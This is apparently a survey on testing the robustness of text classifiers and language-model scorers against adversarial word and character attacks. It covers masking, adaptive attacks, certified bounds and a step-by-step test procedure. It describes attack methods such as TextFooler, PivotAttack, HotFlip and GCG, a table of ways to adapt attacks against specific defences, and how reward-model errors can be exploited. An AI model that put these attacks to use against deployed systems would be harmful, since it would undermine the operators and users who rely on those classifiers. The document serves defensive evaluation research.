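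The table gives their results and a masking result from the tests in which Raina and colleagues lowered DeBERTa's temperature. For BERT and RoBERTa, the "other model" is the same type of model with the original seed. For DeBERTa, it is the same model with its temperature corrected.

| Model under test | Dataset and attack | Texts made on the other model | Texts made on the model under test |
|---|---|---|---|
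| BERT, new seed | SST-2, TextFooler | 45.4% | 3.5% |
| BERT, new seed | SST-2, PWWS | 45.0% | 18.7% |
| BERT, new seed | IMDB, TextFooler | 76.6% | 1.6% |
| RoBERTa, new seed | SST-2, TextFooler | 41.6% | 5.8% |
| DeBERTa, very low temperature | Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% |

The original BERT scored 5.7% on the fixed SST-2 texts, so changing the seed appears to improve the score by 40 points. Almost every defence involves retraining, so a defence could show the same gain without adding any protection. Si and colleagues found that models trained with adversarial data augmentation also did well on the fixed texts but poorly against fresh attacks. Some earlier papers did not state which kind of test they used, so Si and colleagues had to email the researchers to find out.

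The gap is probably large because TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips. The altered text is then just past the boundary between classes, and a model with a slightly different boundary may classify it correctly. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to use examples that the source model places firmly in the wrong class. For text, this would mean letting the attack keep replacing words after its first success. They also suggest choosing a source model as similar as possible to the defended one, such as its undefended baseline, and looking for examples that fool several source models at once. AdvGLUE's word-level examples do fool several source models, but they still target the weak points of BERT and RoBERTa.

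A fixed test set can show that a model is vulnerable, because every valid example that fools the model is a real error. A good score is much weaker evidence that the model is robust. It is useful only if the tester also retrains an undefended model with a new seed and compares the two scores.

### When the defender knows the attacker's synonyms

Some tests give the defender information that a real defender wouldn't have. SAFER, DNE and ASCC all train with a list of synonyms, and earlier tests of these methods used the same list for the attack. In the main benchmark by Li and colleagues, the attacker and the defender built their lists from different word embeddings. To measure how much sharing a list helps the defender, Li and colleagues then repeated the AG News tests with both using the attacker's list.

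| Defence | TextFooler, separate lists | TextFooler, shared list | TextBugger, separate lists | TextBugger, shared list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% | 41.2% | 55.4% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 44.2% |

Undefended BERT scored 19.1% under TextFooler. SAFER scored 27.5 points higher when it used the same synonym list as the attacker, but 14.8 of those points came from sharing that list. DNE and ASCC also lost more than half of their gains when their lists differed from the attacker's.

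The separate lists overlapped a lot. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also had an entry in the attacker's, and for those words, the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. An attacker who deliberately chose words missing from the defender's list might do more damage than TextFooler did here.

Li and colleagues recommend that future tests hide the attacker's list from the defender. A test with a shared list is still useful, but it measures only how well the method works when its assumptions hold. Listing the result in a table alongside that of a method like FreeLB++ is misleading, because FreeLB++ uses no list.

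### Attacks designed for the defence

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, such as new random numbers for each prediction, if it is easy to replace and the attacker can't work it out from the model's answers.

To build an adaptive attack, the tester uses knowledge of the defence to work out why existing attacks might fail against it, then designs one that avoids the problem. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks of very limited use. Researchers tuned the standard attacks and their default settings on older models, so an attack may fail against a new defence simply because it is a poor fit.

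The table lists possible ways an attacker could adapt to some of the defences for text. These ideas are based on how the defences work, and most still need testing.

| Defence | A possible adaptation |
|---|---|
| Spelling correction | Run every trial edit through the corrector, and try spaces and characters that it handles badly |
| Training on a synonym list | Prefer substitutes that are missing from the list |
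| A detector such as RTD-Guard | Reject any replacement that would trigger the detector |
| Voting among random copies | Make similar copies, average their logits and search with the averages |
| A second prefix that adjusts to new texts | Repeat the adjustment for every trial text |

Researchers have already run some tests of this kind. Raina and colleagues' temperature correction is one, because it undoes a specific cause of masking. Charmer's tests of spelling defences are a less clear case. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between breaking a defence within its stated limits and showing that those limits are too narrow. Charmer's tests of robust encodings showed only that the limits were too narrow.

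An adaptive test can also be too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences published at leading machine learning conferences. Almost all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence. In most cases, the defended model was no more robust than an ordinary baseline. All but one of the teams behind the defences agreed that the new attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

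Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than those in the original papers and relied only on known techniques. A common fault in the earlier tests was reusing an attack that had beaten another defence without adapting it to the new one. No single method beat all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. They chose the defences to cover different ideas, so the results don't give a failure rate for defences in general. The defences were also meant to resist small numerical changes to the input, not word swaps. Even so, the results are a strong reason for caution about text defences tested only with a library's default attacks.

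### How to tell whether the attack is working

A low success rate may mean that the attack is faulty. Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks. An attack should never become less successful when it is allowed to make larger changes, and it should eventually succeed every time if there is no limit on the changes. If doubling the length of the search makes more than a little difference, the original search was too short.

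These checks carry over to text fairly easily. An attacker who can replace every word with any other can turn praise into complaint, so if accuracy stays high when word changes are unlimited, the attack's search has failed. The altered texts in this check don't need to keep their original meaning.

One sign of gradient masking is that an attack without gradients succeeds more often than one that uses them. This sign is less reliable for text, because gradients are a poorer guide to word swaps than to pixel changes. A gradient-based attack on text can therefore do worse even when the model isn't masking its gradients.

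A tester who runs several attacks should also combine the results for each text. Let *f*(*a*, *x*) be 1 if the model is still right about text *x* after attack *a*, and 0 if it is wrong. The combined accuracy is

(1/*n*) Σₓ min over *a* of *f*(*a*, *x*)

where *n* is the number of texts. A text counts as correct only if the model survives every attack on it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 texts survive TextFooler and 420 survive BERT-Attack, but only 300 survive both. A real attacker could try both, so the accuracy is 30%, not 50%, 42% or the average of the two.

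In Li and colleagues' AG News results, FreeLB++'s combined accuracy is at most 41.8%, its lowest score under any of the three attacks. RanMASK's lowest score was 37.9%, so FreeLB++'s large lead under TextFooler may shrink a lot or disappear when the attacks are combined. Carlini and colleagues note that combined accuracy is often close to accuracy under the strongest single attack, but checking whether that holds here requires the results for individual texts.

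### Prompt tuning that only seemed robust

An image study shows how much the choice of attack can change a defence's score. In *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) froze a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them much as BERT processes word pieces. They used adversarial training to tune added prompt vectors and a new classification layer. One version had prompts only in the input, while the other had them in every layer, with the patch embeddings trained as well. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

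| Test | Prompts in the input | Prompts in every layer |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.2% | 94.8% |
| Single-step attack | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| Standard PGD | 87.6% | 90.3% |
| Adaptive PGD | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Standard PGD looks for the change *δ* that most increases *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), where *f* is the frozen model without its prompt. The adaptive version differs only in including the prompt, *θ*ₚ. It increases *L*(*f*(*θ*ₚ, *x* + *δ*), *y*), so it attacks the model that the developer would use.

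Eskandar and colleagues call this gradient obfuscation, another name for masking. It also looks like the fixed-test-set mistake, because the standard attack found its examples on one model and the tester scored them on another. Adversarial training had the same fault, because it trained the prompt to resist examples made for the model without the prompt.

Standard PGD did less damage than the single-step attack, which was a warning sign because PGD should be stronger. For the version with prompts in every layer, accuracy was 66.6% under a black-box transfer attack but 5.1% under a black-box attack that queried the finished model and used only its predicted labels. A transfer test can therefore miss a serious weakness, so a tester needs more than one way to check for masking.

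Eskandar and colleagues then trained prompts with the adaptive attack. Accuracy under adaptive PGD rose to 38.3%, but clean accuracy fell to 79.1%. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, accuracy was 19.9%, about half the figure for the attack used in training.

These results don't show that prompt-based text classifiers are just as fragile. Raman and colleagues did not make this mistake, because their attacks queried MVP with its templates in place. The results are more relevant to Yang and Liu's second prefix, since it is unclear whether their attacks took that prefix into account. In 2025, tailored attacks also defeated defences that fine-tune language models to ignore malicious instructions hidden in their input.

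### What a proof can add

A certified defence avoids the problem of weak attacks by proving that no allowed change to a text can alter the answer. Attacks give an upper limit on robustness and proofs give a lower one:

share of texts with a correct, proven answer ≤ true accuracy under the worst allowed change ≤ accuracy under attack

If an attack leaves 60% of texts correct and the defender can prove 45%, the true figure lies between the two.

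One of the main ways to get such a proof for word substitutions is interval bound propagation. It works as follows:

1. For each word, find the lowest and highest value of every number in its embedding and those of its allowed synonyms. This puts the word and its synonyms inside a box.
2. Pass these ranges through the network one layer at a time. If a layer computes *Wx* + *b*, and the range has centre *c* and half-width *r*, the new centre is *Wc* + *b* and the new half-width is |*W*|*r*. Here |*W*| is the matrix *W* with every weight made positive.
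3. Compare the logits at the end. If the lowest possible logit for the correct class is higher than the highest possible logit for any other class, no combination of synonyms can change the answer.

A single pass covers every combination, even when a sentence has trillions of altered versions. But a box also contains points that match no allowed word. In the earlier example, a word at (0, 0) has synonyms at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the correct class leads by 1.5 − *x*₁ − *x*₂. The lead is 1.5 for the original word and 0.5 for either synonym, so the answer never changes. The proof still fails, because the lead is −0.5 at the box's empty corner, (1, 1).

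The bounds tend to get looser from layer to layer, which makes the method hard to use on large networks. Training a model to have tight bounds can also reduce its accuracy. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) compared defences on IMDB using a small convolutional network. Interval-bound training kept accuracy at about 76% under each of three attacks, but lowered clean accuracy from 89.7% to 81.7%.

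Bouri and Saoud's own method limits how quickly the output can change. They compute a matrix *M* in which each entry is at least as large as the steepest possible effect of one input number on one output number. If each input number *j* changes by *δ*ⱼ, then output *i* changes by at most

Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ |*δ*ⱼ|

Training adds the entries of *M* to the loss to keep them small. A pass over IMDB with a recurrent network took 25 seconds, while interval bounds took almost five minutes.

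Small entries make a proof easier but don't guarantee one. If the correct class leads by 3 and each logit can change by at most 1, the lead can't fall below 1, so the classifier's answer can't change. If each logit can change by 2, the lead could fall to −1, so there is no proof.

Bouri and Saoud's headline result is a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, about 16.7 points above interval bounds. Both numbers match the recurrent network's results under the PSO attack, where their method scored 84.3% and interval bounds scored 67.6%. A certified score should be a lower limit on robustness, but a score against one attack is an upper limit.

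A model built on BERT has a reported accuracy of 90.6% under TextFooler, only 1.5 points below its clean accuracy. Such a small drop is a reason to check for masking, because a network might satisfy the penalty by shrinking one layer's outputs and enlarging them again in the next, without becoming more robust.

The follow-up, *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), also limits how quickly the slopes can change. It reports 90.7% "certified" accuracy on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions on ten topics, which is 23.4 points above the 2025 method. Again, the figure matches accuracy under PSO. This time the test included only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack. Clean accuracy was just 63.3%, so accuracy under attack over all texts would be about 0.633 × 0.907 = 57.4%.

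The table repeats this calculation for all four models tested under PSO. The calculation assumes that the 2025 figures cover all texts, as that paper's description suggests.

| Dataset and network | 2026 method, clean | 2026 method, as reported | 2026 method, all texts (estimate) | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% | 84.3% |
| IMDB, recurrent | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% | 84.3% |
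| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% | 67.3% |
| Yahoo! Answers, recurrent | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% | 68.6% |

On this basis, the newer method is worse than the older one in every row, and the same is true under the other two attacks. The claimed improvement seems to come from comparing two different measures.

Even a sound proof covers only the changes its designers specified. In both papers, a word's allowed substitutes are its eight nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in one set of embeddings. TextFooler and PWWS take their substitutes from other sources, so either could pick a word that the proof does not cover. The allowed changes also exclude added words, deleted words and most misspellings. Bouri and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only substitutions that keep the text the same length.

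The list may also pair words that aren't synonyms. If it gives "terrible" as a synonym for "wonderful", the proof guarantees that swapping one for the other won't change the model's answer, even when it should. RanMASK needs no synonym list, but it lowered clean accuracy on AG News.

### A test procedure, in order

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) reported that no established procedure existed for testing the robustness of text classifiers. The following order draws on the advice of Carlini and colleagues and on problems found in tests on text.

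1. **State the limits on the attacker.** List the allowed changes, what the attacker can see and how many queries the attack may use. Without this, nobody can tell whether a successful attack disproves the defence's claim. A low query limit raises accuracy under attack, so include a test with no query limit.
2. **Train fair baselines.** Retrain the undefended model with several seeds, and give it the same number of updates and the same averaging as the defended one. Report clean accuracy for both. Otherwise, a new seed or a few extra templates can pass for a defence.
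3. **Check the attack on the undefended model.** Loosen the limits in stages and plot the accuracy. If it doesn't approach zero, fix the attack first, because a faulty attack makes every defence look good.
4. **Remove known causes of masking.** Calibrate the logits, and average them if the defence uses voting. Later attacks will then have useful scores to follow.
5. **Attack the complete defended model afresh.** Include its corrector, prompt or detector in every query. Use word substitutions and character edits, with at least one source of changes that the defence did not train on, because protection often fails to carry over.
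6. **Try a label-only attack and a transfer attack.** Neither depends on the defended model's confidence scores. For the transfer attack, use several source models and continue until they are confidently wrong. If either attack succeeds where the main ones failed, suspect masking.
7. **Design an attack for this defence.** Work out which part protects the model and try to get around it. Describe the failed attempts as well, so that other researchers can judge how hard the tester tried.
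8. **Have people check the successful examples.** Ask them for the correct label without showing them the original, and include unaltered texts for comparison. If many labels have changed, tighten the limits and run the attack again, so that the search can look for valid examples instead.
9. **Combine the attacks text by text.** Count a text as correct only if the model survives every valid attack on it. Give the margin of error and the variation between training runs, since small leads often fall within both.
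10. **Report any proof separately.** Give the share of texts with a proven answer and the exact set of changes it covers, so that readers don't mistake a score against one attack for a guarantee.
11. **Release the code and the trained models.** Retraining can change the scores, and an outsider may think of an attack that the defence's designers missed.

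## Do the findings hold for large language models?

Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters. Many developers now use much larger generative models, such as those in the Llama or GPT families, and describe the task in a prompt. Wang and Lin left these models out of their 2025 benchmark, mainly because the ones they tried were less accurate than BERT on ordinary text. They argued that a low attack success rate means little if a model is often wrong before the attack.

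The table gives clean accuracy on three of their datasets. The Mistral and ChatGPT figures come from earlier papers.

| Model | How it learned the task | SST-2 | MR | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fine-tuning | 91.5% | 85.6% | 84.4% |
| DeBERTa | Fine-tuning | 95.2% | 90.7% | 87.9% |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | Prompt only | 85.9% | 81.6% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Prompt only | 89.5% | 83.8% | 76.9% |
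| Mistral, 7 billion | Prompt with five examples | – | 88.9% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | Prompt with five examples | 98.0% | – | 76.0% |

The argument holds for MRPC, the paraphrase task, but it was already weak for film reviews. Mistral beat BERT on MR, and ChatGPT-3.5 scored higher than DeBERTa on SST-2. (All of ChatGPT's scores in the comparison are even whole numbers, which suggests a test of only about 50 texts, so its lead could be due to chance.)

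The comparison also favours the small models because they trained on thousands of labelled texts, while the generative models saw five at most. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) added a classification layer to generative models and fine-tuned them, as developers do with BERT. On IMDB, Qwen2.5 models scored at least 95.0% with 0.5 billion parameters and 96.5% with 14 billion. BERT scored 93.7% in the tests of prompt-based training, though possibly on different reviews. Poor clean accuracy is therefore no longer a good reason to leave generative models out. Wang and Lin's other reasons still apply: large models take more computation to test, and their scores depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model.

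### Synonym attacks that see only the label

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested synonym attacks on small generative models and BERT under the same conditions. The attacker saw only the predicted label and could make 100 queries per text.

Without confidence values, an attack can't rank words as TextFooler does. PivotAttack instead hides random words and counts how often the label stays the same, to find a small set of words that keeps the label unchanged while they are visible. In the review "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" was not enough to preserve the label, but keeping both "great" and "character" was. The attack then replaces the words in that set with near-synonyms.

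The table gives PivotAttack's success rates. "Prompt only" means that the model had no training on the task.

| Model | Yelp | Yahoo! Answers | MR | Amazon reviews | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 9.7% | 39.7% | 47.5% | 15.5% | 30.6% |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 8.6% | 37.1% | 33.5% | 11.7% | 32.4% |
| Gemma 3, prompt only | 39.8% | 88.7% | 62.2% | 34.9% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion), prompt only | 16.1% | 93.5% | 44.1% | 21.8% | 52.6% |
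| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion), fine-tuned | 3.9% | 46.2% | 32.1% | 6.5% | 29.6% |

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 lowered the attack success rate on every dataset, and halved it on Yahoo! Answers. A model that is only prompted may score the correct class just slightly above the others on many texts, so that swapping one word for a synonym is enough to change its answer. Whether the model is prompted or fine-tuned seems to matter more here than its size. Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 was harder to attack than BERT on three datasets, about equal on SST-2 and easier on Yahoo! Answers. But DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, was also harder to attack than BERT on four of the five datasets, even though it is smaller.

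The low figures don't show that these models are safe. In Wang and Lin's tests on SST-2, TextFooler succeeded against BERT 92.8% of the time with an average of 90 queries, while PivotAttack succeeded 30.6% of the time with up to 100 queries. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because PivotAttack limits how many words it changes and TextFooler's default settings don't. Still, much of the difference probably comes from TextFooler's access to confidence values.

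Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, propose another label-only attack. It swaps random words until the label flips, then searches for a version closer to the original. It keeps count of which positions most often appear in successful versions and uses the counts to choose which trial texts to submit as queries. Guo and colleagues report that it beat earlier label-only attacks on six models, including BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and there appear to be no comparable published results for the leading models of 2026.

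### Misspellings and noisy text

Large models are also vulnerable to character changes, as Charmer's attack on Llama 2 showed. Ordinary typing errors do less damage. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier work in which misspellings such as "libarary" lowered the performance of both small and large language models, although the larger ones were somewhat more robust.

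*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a language model that marks students' answers. A program altered the answers without searching for changes that would cause the model to make mistakes. Typos and simulated scanning errors made the marks less accurate, but replacing words with synonyms reduced accuracy the most. The paper found that the model could reject an answer because a synonym had changed its meaning or broken its grammar. A human marker might also reject an answer whose meaning had changed, so some of the lost accuracy may not be due to a weakness in the model.

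### Attacks that raise a score

Some language models give a text a score instead of a label. In Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, the researchers studied three kinds:

- A retriever turns a search query and each passage into vectors and scores the passage by how similar they are.
- A reranker reads the query and a passage together, and puts the retriever's best results in a better order.
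- A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, so that training can favour the better ones.

The attacker wants a bad text to outscore a good one. If *s*(*q*, *x*) is the score of text *x* for query or prompt *q*, the attack changes a bad text *x*⁻ into *x′* until

*s*(*q*, *x′*) > *s*(*q*, *x*⁺)

where *x*⁺ is the good text. For a reward model, *x*⁻ is an answer that people rejected and *x*⁺ is the one they preferred. For a search system, an irrelevant passage has to outscore every other candidate.

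Tamber and colleagues edited the texts in three ways. "Rudimentary" edits insert, delete or swap characters and duplicate, delete or swap whole words. The second method, HotFlip, uses gradients to choose new tokens, and the third takes substitutes from a model that predicts hidden words, as BERT-Attack does. A separate attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the score goes up.

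These attacks have no similarity limit, so they can change a text beyond recognition. In one example, the query was whether caffeine is a narcotic. The attack swapped 113 words in a passage about trees until it described rats craving coffee, and the retriever ranked it first. The ranking is wrong because the passage still doesn't answer the question, but this is a different test from changing two words in a film review. The attacks nearly always succeed against undefended models if allowed enough edits, so the number of edits they need is a more useful measure than the success rate.

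### Does training against one attack protect against others?

For most of their defences, Tamber and colleagues alter each training text once and penalise the model if its score rises:

*L* = *L*ₒ + *w* · max(0, *s*(*q*, *x′*) − *s*(*q*, *x*))²

*L*ₒ is the ordinary loss, and *w* sets the strength of the defence. The model can lower a garbled text's score without penalty. The altered texts came from simple edits, HotFlip swaps or inserted sentences. Other versions of the defence used PGD on the embeddings, or a penalty for giving a text and its paraphrase different scores. The combined defence uses all of these except the paraphrase penalty.

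The table gives results for a reward model built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Each cell shows the attack success rate, followed by the average number of steps. Failed attacks count as 512 steps, the maximum.

| Training | Rudimentary edits | HotFlip swaps | Predicted-word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Rudimentary edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
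| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training against rudimentary edits nearly doubled the number of steps that HotFlip needed, and training against HotFlip more than doubled the number that rudimentary edits needed. In the tests on BERT, however, training on character edits did almost nothing to stop TextFooler. Defences may transfer better between HotFlip and rudimentary edits partly because the two attacks are similar, since rudimentary edits include changes to whole words and both attacks tend to produce nonsense.

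None of the defences in the table stopped predicted-word swaps, which produce the most readable text. At its strongest setting, HotFlip training cut HotFlip's success rate from 95.3% to 42.0%, but predicted-word swaps still succeeded 89.7% of the time. Average accuracy on two tests of human preferences fell only from 63.3% to 62.8%, so a developer could reasonably choose that setting.

Protection carried over less well between edits and inserted sentences. For the reranker, training on rudimentary edits slightly raised the success rate of attacks that insert sentences, from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training on inserted text cut that rate to 0.2% but made rudimentary edits slightly more successful. Combining several kinds of training gave the broadest protection and slightly improved ordinary search results.

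A reward model's mistakes can be exploited even without a human attacker. Training pushes a chatbot towards answers that score well, and some may do so because of those mistakes rather than because they are better. Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots with 8 billion parameters, using either an ordinary reward model or one with the combined defence. In one comparison, with another language model as the judge, the chatbot trained with the defended reward model gave the better answer 46.3% of the time and the other chatbot 42.6%. The gain is small, but it suggests that the defence helps outside the attacks used to test it.

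### Adversarial training at a larger scale

Searching for harmful words requires running a large model many times, so some developers perturb the embeddings instead, as PGD and FreeLB do with BERT. Tamber and colleagues limited the computation by taking only one gradient step from a random starting point. Taking only one step may be why PGD gave the reward model so little protection, since short searches also did little to protect BERT.

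Another option is to perturb the model's internal activations, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. Let *h* be the lower layers and *g* the rest of the model. The objective becomes

min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*g*(*h*(*x*) + *δ*), *y*) ]

The perturbation *δ* is added above the lower layers, so those layers have to process each text only once during the search. Howe and colleagues expect methods of this kind to use less computation than searching for actual tokens, but they did not test one. Tamber and colleagues note that earlier PGD-style training of generative models often made them more robust to several kinds of attack but less useful.

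Howe and colleagues built their adversarial examples from real tokens. In each round, they attacked the current model to make 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds took it below 5%. Performance on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

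Training a BERT-sized retriever with the combined defence for text scoring took about 20 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor. The 0.6-billion-parameter reranker took 40 hours on four H100s, and the 3-billion-parameter reward model took 9 hours on four. The reward model is larger than the reranker but took less time, so the amount of training data matters as well as model size. Tamber and colleagues don't give times for ordinary training, so we can't tell how much time the defence added.

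### Does a larger model resist attacks better?

Howe and colleagues tested models from two families, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Their attacks add tokens to a text without changing its existing words, so the results are indirect evidence about attacks that use synonyms or misspellings. The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to choose ten tokens to append to the text.

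Without adversarial training, larger models were harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

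Tamber and colleagues found no steady benefit either, using attacks that change the text itself. They tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong reward model that, as far as they knew, had no adversarial training. The table gives attack success rates.

| Parameters | Rudimentary edits | HotFlip swaps | Predicted-word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% |
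| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% |

The mid-sized model was the most robust, and the largest was no better than the smallest. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a developer can't assume a bigger model will be safer.

Size has a clearer effect once adversarial training begins. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation because each round takes longer. Larger models were also more robust when the attacker put the tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end. Training did not reliably protect models of any size when the tokens were at the start.

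For a model of any given size, the attacker also had the advantage. If the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the old success rate by using less than twice as much computation as before. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually pass to defenders. That is an extrapolation from the models they tested, and it may not apply to attacks that swap words.

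### Can a prompt tell the model to cope with altered text?

A developer could add an instruction such as "ignore spelling mistakes", or have the model correct the text before classifying it. Both would require much less computation than adversarial training, but Liang and colleagues, Howe and colleagues, and Tamber and colleagues tested neither. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) deals with changes to the instructions rather than to the text being classified.

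Results for smaller models suggest that correcting typos would help against some attacks. The word recogniser that Pruthi and colleagues put in front of BERT helped against single-character edits, and a large language model might correct such edits better. But an attacker could still search for typos that the model corrects wrongly, as the Charmer attack did against the recogniser.

Correction is less promising against synonyms. "Engineered circumstances" is correctly spelt English, with no error that would make a corrector change it back to "contrived situations". Paraphrasing the text might remove the attacker's words but could also alter the meaning. An instruction to ignore odd wording leaves the model's weights unchanged and doesn't identify which words the attacker replaced.

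### What a label-only test can't measure

Guo and colleagues say that most commercial services return no confidence scores. A tester who sees only a label can't measure how close a failed swap came to changing the answer, or calibrate the model to rule out masking.

Repeated queries can replace some of this information, but not much when the query limit is low. Dividing 100 queries equally among the words of a 20-word review gives each word five. If hiding a word leaves the label unchanged 80% of the time, an estimate of that rate from five queries would typically be off by about 18 percentage points, too much to rank the words reliably. PivotAttack concentrates its queries on the most promising words, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

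Even thousands of queries may be too few. Tamber and colleagues tested a retriever using simple edits and two search budgets, one allowing up to 8,192 trial versions of each text and the other up to 131,072.

| Retriever | Success rate, smaller search | Success rate, larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Trained on rudimentary edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

With the smaller budget, a tester would conclude that the defence stops nine out of ten attacks. Repeating the larger search on the 300 rejected answers in the reward-model test could take 39 million trial texts, which few people could afford on a paid service. Tamber and colleagues did not run their word and character attacks on GPT 5.1, partly because of the cost and partly because those attacks need the probabilities of individual tokens. They instead used Gemma 3, which they could run themselves. In one example,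 45 word swaps made the 27-billion-parameter version give their chosen one-word answer.

A transfer attack from an open model needs just one query to the closed model per example, but it can miss weaknesses specific to the closed model.
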